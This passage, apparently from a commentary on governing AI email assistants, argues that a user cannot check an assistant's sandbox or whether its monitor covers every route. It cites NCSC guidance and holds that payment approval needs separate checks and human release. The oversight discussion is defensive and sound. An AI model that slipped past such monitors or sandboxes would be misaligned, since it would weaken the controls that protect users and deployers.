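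The brief divides responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool suppliers and users. This is reasonable where each can control their part, but Nadia can't inspect the assistant's sandbox or tell whether its monitor checks every route. Her employer can demand that information from the supplier, and should keep the assistant from sending mail until the supplier provides it.

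Even that may be too permissive under the May guidance from the NCSC and its partners, because Nadia's mailbox probably contains sensitive information. A shared inbox for delivery questions would fit the guidance better. An assistant there could draft replies from a small table of order dates, and the worst likely outcome would be giving a customer the wrong date. An assistant that approved payments from the same inbox would fail David C's test, unless a separate system checked every account number and a person released the money.
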